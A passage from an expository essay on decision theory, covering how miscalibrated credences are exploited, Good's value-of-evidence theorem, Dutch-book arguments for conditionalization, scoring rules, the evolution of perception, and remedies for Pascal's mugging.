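In general, overestimating the chance by d costs d²/2. A small error costs little because it changes few decisions, and the ones it changes were close to break-even. The farmer who overestimated her harvest lost the same amount, for much the same reason.

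If a ticket tout knows the fan's credence, he can offer him tickets at 0.79. The fan buys every one and loses an average of 0.19 each time. As the price approaches 0.80, his average loss approaches 0.20, ten times what the machine cost him. He now makes a mistake on every offer instead of one in five, and each time he overpays by almost the most he would accept. His average loss per offer rises from d²/2 and approaches d, so it grows in proportion to d instead of d².

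| Error in the credence | Cost per offer at random prices | Cost per offer from the tout | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 100 |

The smaller the error, the more a tout proportionally increases its average cost. If a bettor's credence is off by 0.02, the average cost doubles when one offer in a hundred comes from a tout. Brunnermeier and Parker's argument that a little optimism is always beneficial relied on the cost being second-order, so it fails when an opponent sets the terms.

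The tout can find the fan's credence by raising the price a cent at a time until the fan stops buying. He also needs to know that the team wins less often than the fan thinks. He can still lose money on any one game. At a price of $0.80, the fan gains $0.20 six times in ten and loses $0.80 four times in ten. Over 100 games, the fan loses an average of $20, with a standard deviation of about $5, so the tout is almost certain to profit.

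If the fan were too pessimistic, with a credence of 0.4, the tout would buy tickets from him at just over 0.40. An opponent who knows the true chance and can take either side wins, on average, nearly the full gap between the bettor's credence and the true chance on each ticket, and has nothing to win only if the bettor's credence is accurate.

### Why free evidence is worth having

The fan could correct his error by looking up the record. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

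Let U(A, s) be the utility of act A if the world is in state s. An agent who decides now can expect

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_A \sum_s P(s)\,U(A,s)$$

Suppose she can first learn which of several possible results, e₁, e₂ and so on, is true. She will conditionalize on the result and then choose the best act, so before she looks she can expect

$$V_{\text{later}} = \sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_A \sum_s P(s\mid e_k)\,U(A,s)$$

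Let B be the act she would choose now. If she looked at the evidence and then chose B whatever the result, her expected utility would be exactly V_now, because her possible posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the results, average to her prior. But after each result she can choose the act that is then best, which is at least as good as B. So V_later is at least as large as V_now, and it is larger if some result she considers possible would make another act better than B.

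Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, has an example that can serve as a numerical case. Alice thinks her team has a 0.75 chance of winning if Jake pitches and a 0.25 chance if he doesn't. She considers both equally likely, so her credence in a win is 0.5. The team's website says who is pitching. If she can buy a ticket that pays 1 dollar for a win, these are her expected gains:

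| Price | Without looking | After looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 0.60, for example, she would not buy without looking. If she looks, she has a 0.5 chance of finding that Jake is pitching, in which case she buys and gains 0.15 on average. At 0.20 she buys whoever is pitching, and at 0.80 she never buys, so the website is no use to her at either price.

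Good's theorem concerns what an agent expects by her own credences, and evidence can still hurt someone whose credences are wrong. Suppose tickets cost 0.85, more than the optimistic fan will pay. The tout now gives him a free, honest scouting report. Such reports are favourable before 60% of the team's wins and 40% of its losses. A favourable report raises the fan's odds on a win from 4:1 to 6:1, a credence of about 0.857, so he buys. But the true chance of a win after a favourable report is only about 0.69. The fan expected to gain 0.004 a game from the report, but he loses an average of 0.08 a game by using it. He needs to see the record, which would correct his initial credence of 0.8.

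### When free evidence does harm

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false". The proof is valid, but it depends on several assumptions.

It assumes that looking changes nothing except what the agent knows. If the seller sees Alice check the website and refuses to deal with her, she loses the expected gain of 0.10 from buying a ticket at 0.40. It also assumes that knowledge is neither good nor bad in itself, so it doesn't apply to someone who would rather not hear the score before watching a recording of the game, or to a patient who wants to go on hoping.

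The agent must also expect to respond well to what she learns. Someone who knows she will panic and sell all her shares after one bad result may be wise not to check the price every day.

Good's proof also assumes that Alice becomes certain of the result. If she glimpses the pitcher in bad light and becomes only 80% sure that it is Jake, her credence in a win should become 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proves that free evidence of this uncertain kind never lowers expected utility either.

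The theorem fails for people with imprecise credences, who can say only that a probability lies in some range. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows this for the plausible existing rules about how such people should decide. Suppose Alice has a credence of exactly 0.5 that a fair coin landed heads, but can place her credence that a certain horse won yesterday's race only between 0.1 and 0.9. A friend who knows both results offers to tell her whether "the coin landed heads" and "the horse won" match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, her credence in heads must equal her credence that the horse won, so it spreads to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. If they don't match, it spreads to the same range.

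Before hearing from her friend, Alice would pay $0.40 for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and she would expect to gain $0.10. Afterwards, if she judges each option by the lowest expected value in her range, the ticket might be worth only $0.10 to her, so she turns it down. She can foresee that she will turn it down whatever her friend says, so she has a reason not to listen.

### A bookmaker who knows only the plan

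Good assumed that the agent will conditionalize. The philosopher David Lewis devised a betting argument that she should, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. The bookmaker in the argument doesn't need to know more than the bettor about what will happen.

Suppose that the team's best player is injured, and the fan has a credence of 0.5 that he will be fit for the next game. At present he thinks that the team's chance of winning if the player is fit is 0.6. But he knows that he gets carried away, and that on hearing the player is fit he will move to 0.8. The bookmaker proposes two trades now and a third if the player turns out to be fit:

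1. The fan sells the bookmaker, for 0.60, a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the team wins. If the player isn't fit, the fan refunds the price and the ticket is void.
2. The fan buys, for 0.10, a ticket that pays 0.20 if the player is fit.
3. Once the player is fit, the fan buys, for 0.80, a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the team wins.

Each trade looks fair to the fan when he makes it. Together they produce these results for him:

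| Trade | Player not fit | Player fit, team wins | Player fit, team loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the ticket on a win | 0 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| Buys the ticket on fitness | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Buys the ticket on a win | 0 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The bettor loses 10 cents whatever happens. If he planned to move to a credence below 0.6, the bookmaker could reverse the trades. The bookmaker would have no gap to exploit if the bettor planned to move to exactly 0.6, as conditionalization requires. The argument applies only to people with a settled plan, because otherwise the bookmaker can't tell at the start which way to trade.

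The main objection, which Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher developed, is that a bettor who knows his own plan can work out the loss in advance. He will then refuse the first two trades, even though each looks fair on its own. So having such a plan doesn't guarantee a loss.

This is correct, but refusing the early trades protects the fan only if the bookmaker doesn't then offer the third. If he does, the fan has a 0.5 chance of paying 0.80 for a ticket that he now thinks would be worth 0.60. By his present credences, he should expect to lose 0.10, the same amount as before. Today he would most like to stop himself from making that purchase. The objection therefore shows that the loss isn't certain, but the fan still has a reason to change his plan.

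David Christensen raised a different objection. Two spouses with different credences could lose money to the same bookmaker in the same way, and nobody would call either of them irrational. It isn't obvious why a person has to agree with his later self any more than with his wife. This seems a good reason not to treat the argument as proof that conditionalizing makes beliefs more reasonable. But the couple would still be wise to agree on one set of prices before either places a bet.

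### Scores derived from decisions

The fan's expected loss to the machine that set prices at random was half his squared error. Levinstein uses a 1989 theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish to generalize this result. When people don't know which decisions they will face, their expected loss from having the wrong credence is a proper scoring rule.

Philosophers who value accuracy for its own sake have found it hard to explain why a measure of accuracy has to be proper, since some natural measures are not. Suppose a ball is drawn at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball, and each credence is scored by its absolute difference from the truth, which is 1 for the colour drawn and 0 for the others. A person with credence 1/3 in each colour is off by 2/3 on the colour drawn and by 1/3 on each of the others, for a total of 4/3. A person with credence 0 in every colour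 is off by only 1, so these absurd credences get the better score whichever ball is drawn.

Levinstein starts from practical decisions instead. Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her utilities are −1 if she takes it and it rains, −2 if she takes it and it stays dry, −4 if she leaves it and it rains, and 0 if she leaves it and it stays dry. If her credence in rain is x, taking the umbrella has expected utility x − 2 and leaving it has expected utility −4x, so she should take it when x is above 2/5.

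A wrong choice makes her worse off by 3 if it rains and by 2 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total of 5 gives losses of 0.60 and 0.40. She would face the same losses with a ticket that costs $0.40 and pays $1 if it rains. If it rains, she misses a gain of $0.60 by not buying, and if it stays dry, she loses $0.40 by buying. We can reduce every choice between two options in this way to a threshold q, which acts as the price (here 0.40), and a number for the stakes (here 5).

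If the umbrella were the only thing that depended on Alice's credence, 0.41 would serve her as well as 0.99 on a rainy day. But she will probably use her credence for other decisions with other thresholds. Let m(q) be how likely she is to face a threshold near q, multiplied by the stakes she expects there. The expected loss from a credence of x is then

$$g_1(x)=\int_x^1 (1-q)\,m(q)\,dq \qquad\quad g_0(x)=\int_0^x q\,m(q)\,dq$$

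where g₁ applies if it rains and g₀ if it doesn't. The first integral covers the tickets she should have bought but didn't, and the second covers those she bought and shouldn't have. Schervish's theorem says that these two functions always form a proper scoring rule. If m is positive almost everywhere, the rule is strictly proper, meaning that Alice expects every other credence to do worse than her own.

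Different expectations about future decisions produce different scoring rules:

| Weight m(q) | Resulting rule | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| The same at every threshold | Squared error | Every price is equally likely and the stakes are equal |
| 1/(q(1 − q)) | Logarithmic | Decisions depend on very small or very large chances |
| 1/(2q² − 2q + 1)^{3/2} | Spherical | Most decisions depend on whether the credence is above or below one half |

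Levinstein thinks no single scoring rule suits every belief. He would pay far more for insurance if his credence that his house will burn down were 0.01 rather than 0.0001, so something close to the logarithmic rule suits that belief. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million wouldn't affect anything he does. For rain, most of his decisions depend on whether the chance is above or below about one half.

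The choice of scoring rule also affects which evidence is worth collecting. Suppose Alice can either learn who is pitching or take a 20% chance of learning who won. Under squared error, her expected loss is 0.1875 if she learns the pitcher and 0.2 if she takes the gamble, so she prefers the first. Under the logarithmic rule, the losses are about 0.56 and 0.55, so she prefers the gamble. The logarithmic rule suits someone whose decisions depend on extreme probabilities, and certainty is worth more to such a person. But Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed that conditionalization is the way of updating that minimizes expected loss under every proper scoring rule.

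Levinstein assumes that beliefs have no value of their own and don't affect the events they are about, which excludes both the pleasure of hoping and bribes like the one the imps offered Emily. The theorem also requires m to stay the same whatever credence Alice has. The tout breaks this condition, because he waits to find out what a customer believes and then puts all his offers just below it. If the true chance is p and the weights are fixed, a credence of c that is too high costs

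$$\int_p^c (q-p)\,m(q)\,dq$$

This is roughly proportional to the square of the error when the error is small and m varies smoothly. The formula does not cover an opponent who moves the weight to wherever the error is.

### One belief with many uses

The utilitarian prior was proposed in the hope that a longer horizon would keep useful beliefs close to the evidence. Schervish's theorem suggests that this will work when the believer expects many decisions with different thresholds. For a single decision, a belief only has to be on the right side of one threshold. If the fan knows that the only ticket he will ever see costs 0.40, a credence of 0.8 is as good as 0.6. But if he expects many offers, some will probably be priced between 0.6 and 0.8, where the two credences lead to different choices. If prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of at least one such price is 20% with one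 offer, 67% with five and 99% with twenty.

Suppose that believing 0.8 instead of 0.6 gives him a single pleasure worth 0.50. If he loses 0.02 a bet, his losses cancel out the pleasure after 25 bets. But if he bets once a year and discounts at 0.95, his total losses are worth at most 0.40 today, so he keeps the false belief however many years he plans to bet. If the pleasure returns with every bet, as the farmer's did with every harvest, more bets don't give him a reason to drop the belief either.

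Many uses of a belief also remove large errors much more effectively than small ones. An error of 0.02 costs only 0.0002 a bet, so the fan would have to make 2,500 bets before the losses equalled a pleasure worth 0.50.

The argument also works only if the bettor uses the same credence for every purpose. A fan who talks as if his credence is 0.8 among friends but uses 0.6 when he bets gets the pleasure without the losses. We can study what happens when an agent can't separate its uses of a belief in this way by looking at perception.

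### Perception selected for payoff

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution shaped human senses to show what matters for survival and reproduction, and that they hide what the world is really like. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where the icons are useful partly because they look nothing like the circuits and files behind them. Mark et al. (2010) point out that a simplified display needs less information, which saves time and energy.

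*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) supports this view with a theorem about two strategies. The "Truth" strategy identifies the state of the world that most probably caused each stimulus, and chooses the stimulus whose most probable cause has the highest payoff. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoff for each stimulus over all its possible causes, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the stimulus with the highest average.

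In their example, there are three foods and two stimuli:

| Food | Payoff | Prior | Probability of stimulus 1 | Probability of stimulus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 4 | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Stimulus 1 most probably comes from food B, and stimulus 2 from food C. Since B is better than C, the Truth organism chooses stimulus 1. But stimulus 2 has a one in five chance of coming from food A, which is worth far more than the others. On average, stimulus 1 is worth 5 and stimulus 2 is worth 6.6, so the Fitness-only organism does better by choosing stimulus 2.

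Prakash and colleagues conclude that trying to estimate the true state of the world brings no evolutionary benefit, but the example doesn't support so strong a claim. Both organisms have the same accurate posteriors, and the Fitness-only organism wins because it uses all of them, whereas the Truth organism ignores everything but its best guess. The Fitness-only organism is following ordinary expected-utility theory. In the same way, a person with a one in five chance of a serious illness should take precautions even though she is probably healthy. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen made a related objection on the blog Leiter Reports (2019), arguing that the earlier simulations compare a strategy that accurately represents payoffs with one that accurately represents something else.

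According to the theorem, over all possible payoffs and priors, the Fitness-only strategy drives out the Truth strategy with probability at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of stimuli the organism can distinguish. This bound is 1/3 for four stimuli and 0.98 for 101. But the derivation assumes that the two strategies' top-ranked stimuli are unrelated, even though both strategies use the same payoffs and posteriors. If each stimulus had only one possible cause, the two strategies would always make the same choice.

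*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when an animal has several goals. Its example is a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog did nothing but lay eggs, it could see fresh water and very salty water as the same, since both are bad for the eggs. But if the best food is in fresh water, a hungry frog that can't tell the two apart can't find it, so the frog needs to see how salty the water is.

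The simulations use 11 resources, ordered from 1 to 11. Each agent sees every resource as either red or green. Its perception counts as veridical if a single boundary separates the colours, for example if 1 to 5 are red and 6 to 11 are green. Each simulation starts with 1,000 agents whose perceptual systems are random, and about 99% of these systems are not veridical.

In each of 100 rounds, an agent faces between 2 and 11 resources and a task that assigns a payoff to each resource. It knows the payoffs for the current task, works out whether red or green is worth more on average, and takes a resource of that colour. Agents then reproduce in proportion to their total payoff, with a 0.001 chance that each colour in the offspring's perceptual system flips. An agent can adapt its choices to each task, but not its perceptions.

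The researchers excluded tasks in which the payoff rises or falls all the way from 1 to 11, because those would favour veridical perception automatically. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of tasks, and counted how often the most common perceptual system at the end was veridical:

| Number of possible tasks | Simulations in which veridical perception won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
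| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With one task, most populations ended up with the kind of perception Hoffman predicts. Even the 8% were largely accidental, because the best resources in those simulations happened to lie near one end of the scale. With 2,000 tasks, 82% of surviving agents divided the resources as evenly as possible, into five and six. Another 11% differed from this only in the colour of one resource at the end of the scale.

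Veridical perception may not need hundreds of tasks to win, because the variety of the tasks matters too. In a second set of simulations with only two tasks, it won about 10% of the time when the two payoff curves were almost identical, 91% when they overlapped by half, and 100% when they overlapped by a tenth. This supports the idea that using a belief for many different purposes pushes it towards the truth.

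Berke and colleagues' result is consistent with the theorem. Prakash and colleagues give both of their organisms the same senses and compare two ways of choosing. In Berke and colleagues' simulations, every agent chooses by average payoff, as the Fitness-only strategy does, and only the agents' senses differ. Prakash and colleagues argue that their theorem also covers changing payoffs, since both organisms face the same payoffs at any moment. But their winning organism recalculates what each stimulus is worth whenever its payoffs change, so their argument doesn't show that fixed senses tuned to one payoff would also be good for the next.

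*Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* (Angelucci et al.) reaches a conclusion similar to Berke and colleagues' in a different way. In its model of a changing environment, gathering apparently useless information increases fitness, up to a point.

The simulations depend on the assumption that goals can't alter the senses, which psychologists still dispute. If a frog saw water differently when it was hungry than when it was about to lay eggs, each way of seeing could be specialized for one task. An animal with more dimensions of perception than tasks could also use a separate dimension for each task. Neighbouring resources also need to have similar payoffs, or knowing their order would be useless. Berke and colleagues conclude that people, with their many goals, perceive the world as it is. That conclusion goes well beyond simulations of agents that sort 11 resources into two colours,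 but they make it doubtful that selection for payoff generally favours false perceptions.

These simulations also choose resources at random, much as the machine chose the fan's ticket prices. In one of Berke and colleagues' example payoff functions, resources 1 to 11 are worth 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. An agent that sees 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green will choose green, which is worth 11 on average. An opponent who knew the boundary could offer resource 11 every time, and the agent would get nothing.

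## Pascal's mugging

The ticket tout made money by learning a bettor's credence and setting his price just below it. The opponent in Pascal's mugging instead chooses the size of the prize he promises. He can exploit a victim even if her credences are perfectly accurate, as long as her credence in his promise is above zero and her utility has no upper limit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens that, if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s more than seven trillion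 levels high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger than that.

A complexity prior can't offset such numbers. It can offset a promise to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, because a hypothesis that takes 332 bits to write down has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But suppose the stranger promises to save a googolplex of lives, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. His story would have to take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits to write down to offset that, and it doesn't, because the number itself takes only 11 characters, or 88 bits, in Python: `10**10**100`. The utility at stake in a hypothesis can therefore grow much faster than its prior shrinks.

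Yudkowsky considered penalizing hypotheses that need a lot of time or memory to compute, as well as those with long descriptions. That would stop the mugger, but it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which would take far less computing than real galaxies. He was worried about an AI that does this arithmetic strictly, not about people, who would laugh at the mugger and walk on.

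### A mugger without a gun

In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the threat into an offer. His mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a fictional Pascal a reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet. Pascal assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) to the mugger having magic powers and using them to keep any promise he makes. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days, 99 more than the wallet is worth to him, so Pascal hands it over.

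This Pascal values every extra day equally, has no aversion to risk and does not discount the future. The mugger admits that the last two conditions only make things easier for him. The change from threat to offer matters more, because an agent who resolves never to give in to threats can still accept a gift. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 LessWrong post, points out that she can defend herself against Yudkowsky's mugger with such a resolution.

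Pascal also makes the tactical mistake of naming his credence before he hears the promise. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares this to going first in a game where two players each name a number and the higher one wins, which nobody should agree to do. Baumann also notes that Pascal had earlier given the right answer himself, when he put the chance of getting 100 livres back from the mugger at perhaps one in a thousand and the chance of getting 20,000 much lower.

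But the order of play may not matter if the mugger's magic works equally well at any scale. The 2010 post argues that Pascal's credence is the probability that the man has magic, multiplied by the probability that he keeps his word if he does, and neither factor obviously depends on the number of days promised. One commenter replied that a promise to do a card trick is far more believable than a promise of quadrillions of years. That seems right, but it shows only that credence should fall as the promise grows, not that it should fall as fast as the promise grows.

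In a later essay, *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) complained that Bostrom's number was too small to show the real difficulty. He was willing to give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of being a magician. The difficulty arises with numbers like a googolplex, which are large enough to outweigh any penalty based on the length of the story.

### One demand under three priors

Suppose a mugger demands 5 units of utility and promises n units in return. Leaving aside any effect of n, the weight on the evidence is 10⁻⁹ that he is honest and almost exactly 1 that he is lying.

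An ordinary expected-utility maximizer has a credence of 10⁻⁹ in the promise, however large the promised amount n is. Her expected return is 10⁻⁹ × n, so she pays when n is more than 5 billion.

A follower of the utilitarian prior also multiplies each weight by the value if true. If the mugger is lying, the best she can do is keep her 5 units. If he is honest, she can hand them over and end up with n. The two weights become 5 and 10⁻⁹ × n, and her credence in his honesty is

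$$p=\frac{10^{-9}\,n}{5+10^{-9}\,n}$$

She pays when pn is more than 5, which means when

$$10^{-9}\,n^2 > 25 + 5\times10^{-9}\,n$$

This is true when n is about 158,000 or more. The promise has raised the credence given to it from one in a billion to about one in 32,000.

The third agent applies a leverage penalty, which divides the weight of a hypothesis by the size of the effect it would let her have. Her credence in the promise is about 10⁻⁹/n, so her expected return is about 10⁻⁹ for every n, and she never pays.

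| Promise | Ordinary: credence | Ordinary: expected return | Utilitarian: credence | Utilitarian: expected return | Leverage penalty: expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.000001 | 0.0000002 | 0.0002 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 200,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0002 | 0.00004 | 8 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 10 | 0.67 | 6.7 billion | 10⁻⁹ |

At 5 billion, when the ordinary agent starts to pay, the follower of the utilitarian prior already thinks the mugger is as likely to be honest as not, so she would also stake half her fortune on him in other matters.

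When honesty has weight w, the ordinary agent's threshold is 5/w and the utilitarian agent's is close to 5/√w. If evidence makes the mugger a hundred times less credible, he must promise the ordinary agent a hundred times as much, but the utilitarian agent only about ten times as much. The utilitarian agent's threshold also depends on where she puts the zero of her utility scale, as the paperclip AI's priors do. It rises to about 2.2 million if she counts everything she owns, say 1,000 units including the 5.

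For any given n, all these expected returns are finite, so each agent would refuse if the mugger demanded enough. The mugger gets around this limit by choosing n last. Pascal's original wager has no such limit because its reward is infinite.

### Promises that point the other way

The original hope for the utilitarian prior was that extravagant promises would cancel once all the alternatives were listed. One alternative is that the mugger is perverse and will take n units from the agent if she pays. If the ordinary agent gives this the same credence as the original promise, the two cancel exactly and she keeps her 5 units.

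The honest-mugger and perverse-mugger hypotheses don't cancel under the utilitarian prior. The rule multiplies the honest hypothesis by n but the perverse one by only 5, because the best the victim can do against a perverse mugger is refuse and keep her 5 units. Adding the perverse hypothesis raises her threshold from about 158,116 to about 158,119. A full list of hypotheses gives her almost no protection because the size of the disaster adds no weight to a hypothesis on which she should do nothing.

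Even for the ordinary agent, the balance must be extremely precise. Suppose her credence in the honest mugger is 10⁻⁹ and her credence in the perverse one is lower by one part in a billion, a difference of 10⁻¹⁸. If n is 10³⁰, that difference alone still gives paying an expected return of 10¹².

Commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* disagreed about which way the difference would go. One said that typing random letters might as easily cause as prevent a catastrophe in some outer universe, and nobody worries about that. Another answered that the mugger has told us what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third thought that someone who opens with an outrageous and profitable claim no longer deserves that presumption. If the third is right, the agent has to refuse no matter what she loses by it, and a second crook could charge her for an escort out of the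 alley.

In 2013 Yudkowsky rejected cancellation because, even if the priors for saving and killing matched perfectly, the words "I will save them" would not be exactly as likely on both hypotheses. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, defend a more careful version. They would let Pascal discount the mugger's offer provided that refusing may bring him many other equally large rewards that nobody has mentioned. This parallels the objection from rival gods. The condition is hard to meet, because Pascal needs a reason to think that the unmentioned rewards match the mentioned one, and the mugger has just given him at least a little evidence that they don't.

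### Sums that do not settle

Considering every alternative leads to a worse problem, which arises even without a mugger. Expected utility is the sum of each hypothesis's weight times its utility. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the utilities are 2, −4, 8 and so on. The products alternate between +1 and −1, so the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and the agent has no expected utility to maximize.

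The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that this is unavoidable for a large class of agents. His agent feeds a number into an unknown device, which returns another number, and her utility depends on what comes back. She has tried finitely many inputs so far. The theorem has three conditions:

- She gives positive credence to every computable function that fits her results so far.
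- Those credences have a positive lower bound that a program could calculate from each function's place in a numbered list of programs.
- Her utility, ignoring its sign, is always at least as large as some computable function that grows without limit.

The expected utility of any untried input then fails to converge.

The proof uses a function B(x), the largest output that any of the first x programs on the list gives for the input in question. No computable function stays above B. If one did, a program could look up its own place on the list, calculate the function's value there and return a larger number, so B would exceed the function at that point. For each record-setting program, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has observed and yields a utility at least as large as the record. The agent's credence in these hypotheses shrinks no faster than some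 computable function, while their utilities grow as fast as B. Infinitely many of them therefore contribute at least 1, or less than −1, to the expected-utility sum, so the sum does not converge.

Expected utility always converges when the utility function is bounded, so the computable utility functions that give such an agent an expected utility are exactly the bounded ones.

A second paper, de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on the whole sequence of its perceptions. If a program can find perceptions of ever greater utility, every policy has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined. If the same holds for ever worse perceptions too, it is undefined. (The abstract claims the stronger conclusion for any unbounded utility function, which is more than the main theorem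 proves.)

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, although she would have to rule out some computable worlds in advance. She could have a utility function that no program can calculate. She could also care about the world and not only about her perceptions of it, which he thinks is more natural, since people care about their families and not just about seeing them. His theorem would not apply to such an agent, but her expected utilities still might not converge. He calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest approach.

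### A ceiling on utility

If nothing can be worth more than a million units to the ordinary agent, the mugger's best offer has an expected return of 10⁻⁹ × 1,000,000, or 0.001, and she refuses. Any limit below 5 billion would lead her to refuse this demand.

The follower of the utilitarian prior needs a much lower ceiling than someone with ordinary credences. If her ceiling is a million and the mugger promises that much, her credence in him rises to about 0.0002, and she expects a return of about 200 for her 5 units. She is safe only if her ceiling is below about 158,000. So a ceiling chosen for ordinary credences may fail badly when someone sets credences by usefulness.

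*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that nobody knows where to set the limit on utility. A limit based on how much pleasure a person can have in one lifetime would be wrong for someone who lives longer, and someone like Gandhi, who wants to relieve the suffering of all mankind, has a goal that grows with the population. An immortal agent that had reached its limit would have no reason to do anything more, and might sit there and starve.

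The last objection works only against a utility function that rises steadily and then stops. Utility can instead approach the ceiling without ever reaching it. Let x units of good have a utility of

$$u(x)=1{,}000{,}000\times\frac{x}{x+1{,}000{,}000}$$

If an agent's utility keeps rising toward a limit of 1,000,000 without reaching it, she always prefers more. Suppose she already has 99 million units, which give her a utility of 990,000. She will refuse any gamble with more than a 1% chance of losing everything, even if the other 99% would multiply her fortune a trillion times, because no prize can raise her utility above 1,000,000. Many people would call that excessively cautious, but no mugger can exploit it by inflating the prize.

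### Treating small chances as zero

Another remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, without changing the utilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues for such a rule in his 2019 paper "How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility".

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes how to exploit someone who crudely ignores small probabilities. If a friend ignores any chance of 1 in 20 or less, you can offer to roll a twenty-sided die, pay him a penny on any number from 1 to 19, and take everything he owns on a 20. He thinks he can't lose. Lowering the threshold only means the exploit takes more rounds. If he ignores chances of one in a million, you can pay him a penny a round to accept that chance of ruin. After a million rounds, he has earned at most $10,000 and has had a 63% chance of losing everything.

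He could avoid this by considering the million rounds together, since 63% is far above his threshold. But he would then need a rule for which risks to group, and a lifetime of small risks adds up to a large one. The threshold also fails suddenly. If he ignores chances below 10⁻⁸, he can dismiss the mugger at a credence of 10⁻⁹, but a conjuring trick that raises his credence to 10⁻⁷ leaves him defenceless against an unlimited promise.

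Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, proposes a milder response. People are bad at estimating tiny probabilities, so Pascal should plan ahead for the mistakes he may make in the alley. Suppose half of all muggers deserve a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and half deserve 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal can't tell which are which. His guess carries no information, so the right credence is the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, whatever he guesses. The muggers ask for his guess and offer just enough to make his expected return, calculated from that guess, 1.5 on a wallet worth 1.

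If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. These are really worth only 0.75, so Pascal should plan to refuse. But if he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are worth more than 7,500. Pascal should therefore refuse muggers who seem relatively honest and pay those who seem especially shifty. Russell calls this bizarre, and admits that correcting for error never blocks every mugging. Any correction is finite, so a large enough promise overcomes it.

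An agent who plans ahead also counts future losses, because somebody who pays one mugger will soon meet others. If a policy of paying would eventually take all of the ordinary agent's 1,000,000 units, and only one promise were ever in question, n would have to exceed 10¹⁵ instead of 5 billion. The mugger can promise more than that just as easily.

### The leverage penalty and a hole in the sky

The economist Robin Hanson suggested the idea behind the leverage penalty in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. If n people exist, very few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all n. Someone who doesn't yet know whether she is in that position should therefore have a credence of roughly 1/n that she is.

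Yudkowsky adopted this 1/n penalty in 2013 as the best proposal he knew, but only in combination with a complexity penalty. With a credence of exactly 1/n, a promise to save n lives has an expected value of one life whatever n is, which is well worth five dollars. The agent's total expected value would also be infinite, because it would count one life for the promise of n, another for n + 1, and so on. If the complexity penalty multiplies the credence in a hypothesis of L bits by a further 2⁻ᴸ, each contribution is about 2⁻ᴸ and the sum is finite. De Blanc's theorem then no longer applies, because the credences fall as fast as the stakes rise, which is too fast for any computable lower bound.

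Hiller and Hasan's mugger finds a way round a similar rule. Pascal says that his credence in a promise of x days of bliss is

$$\frac{1}{10^6\times(x+1{,}000)}$$

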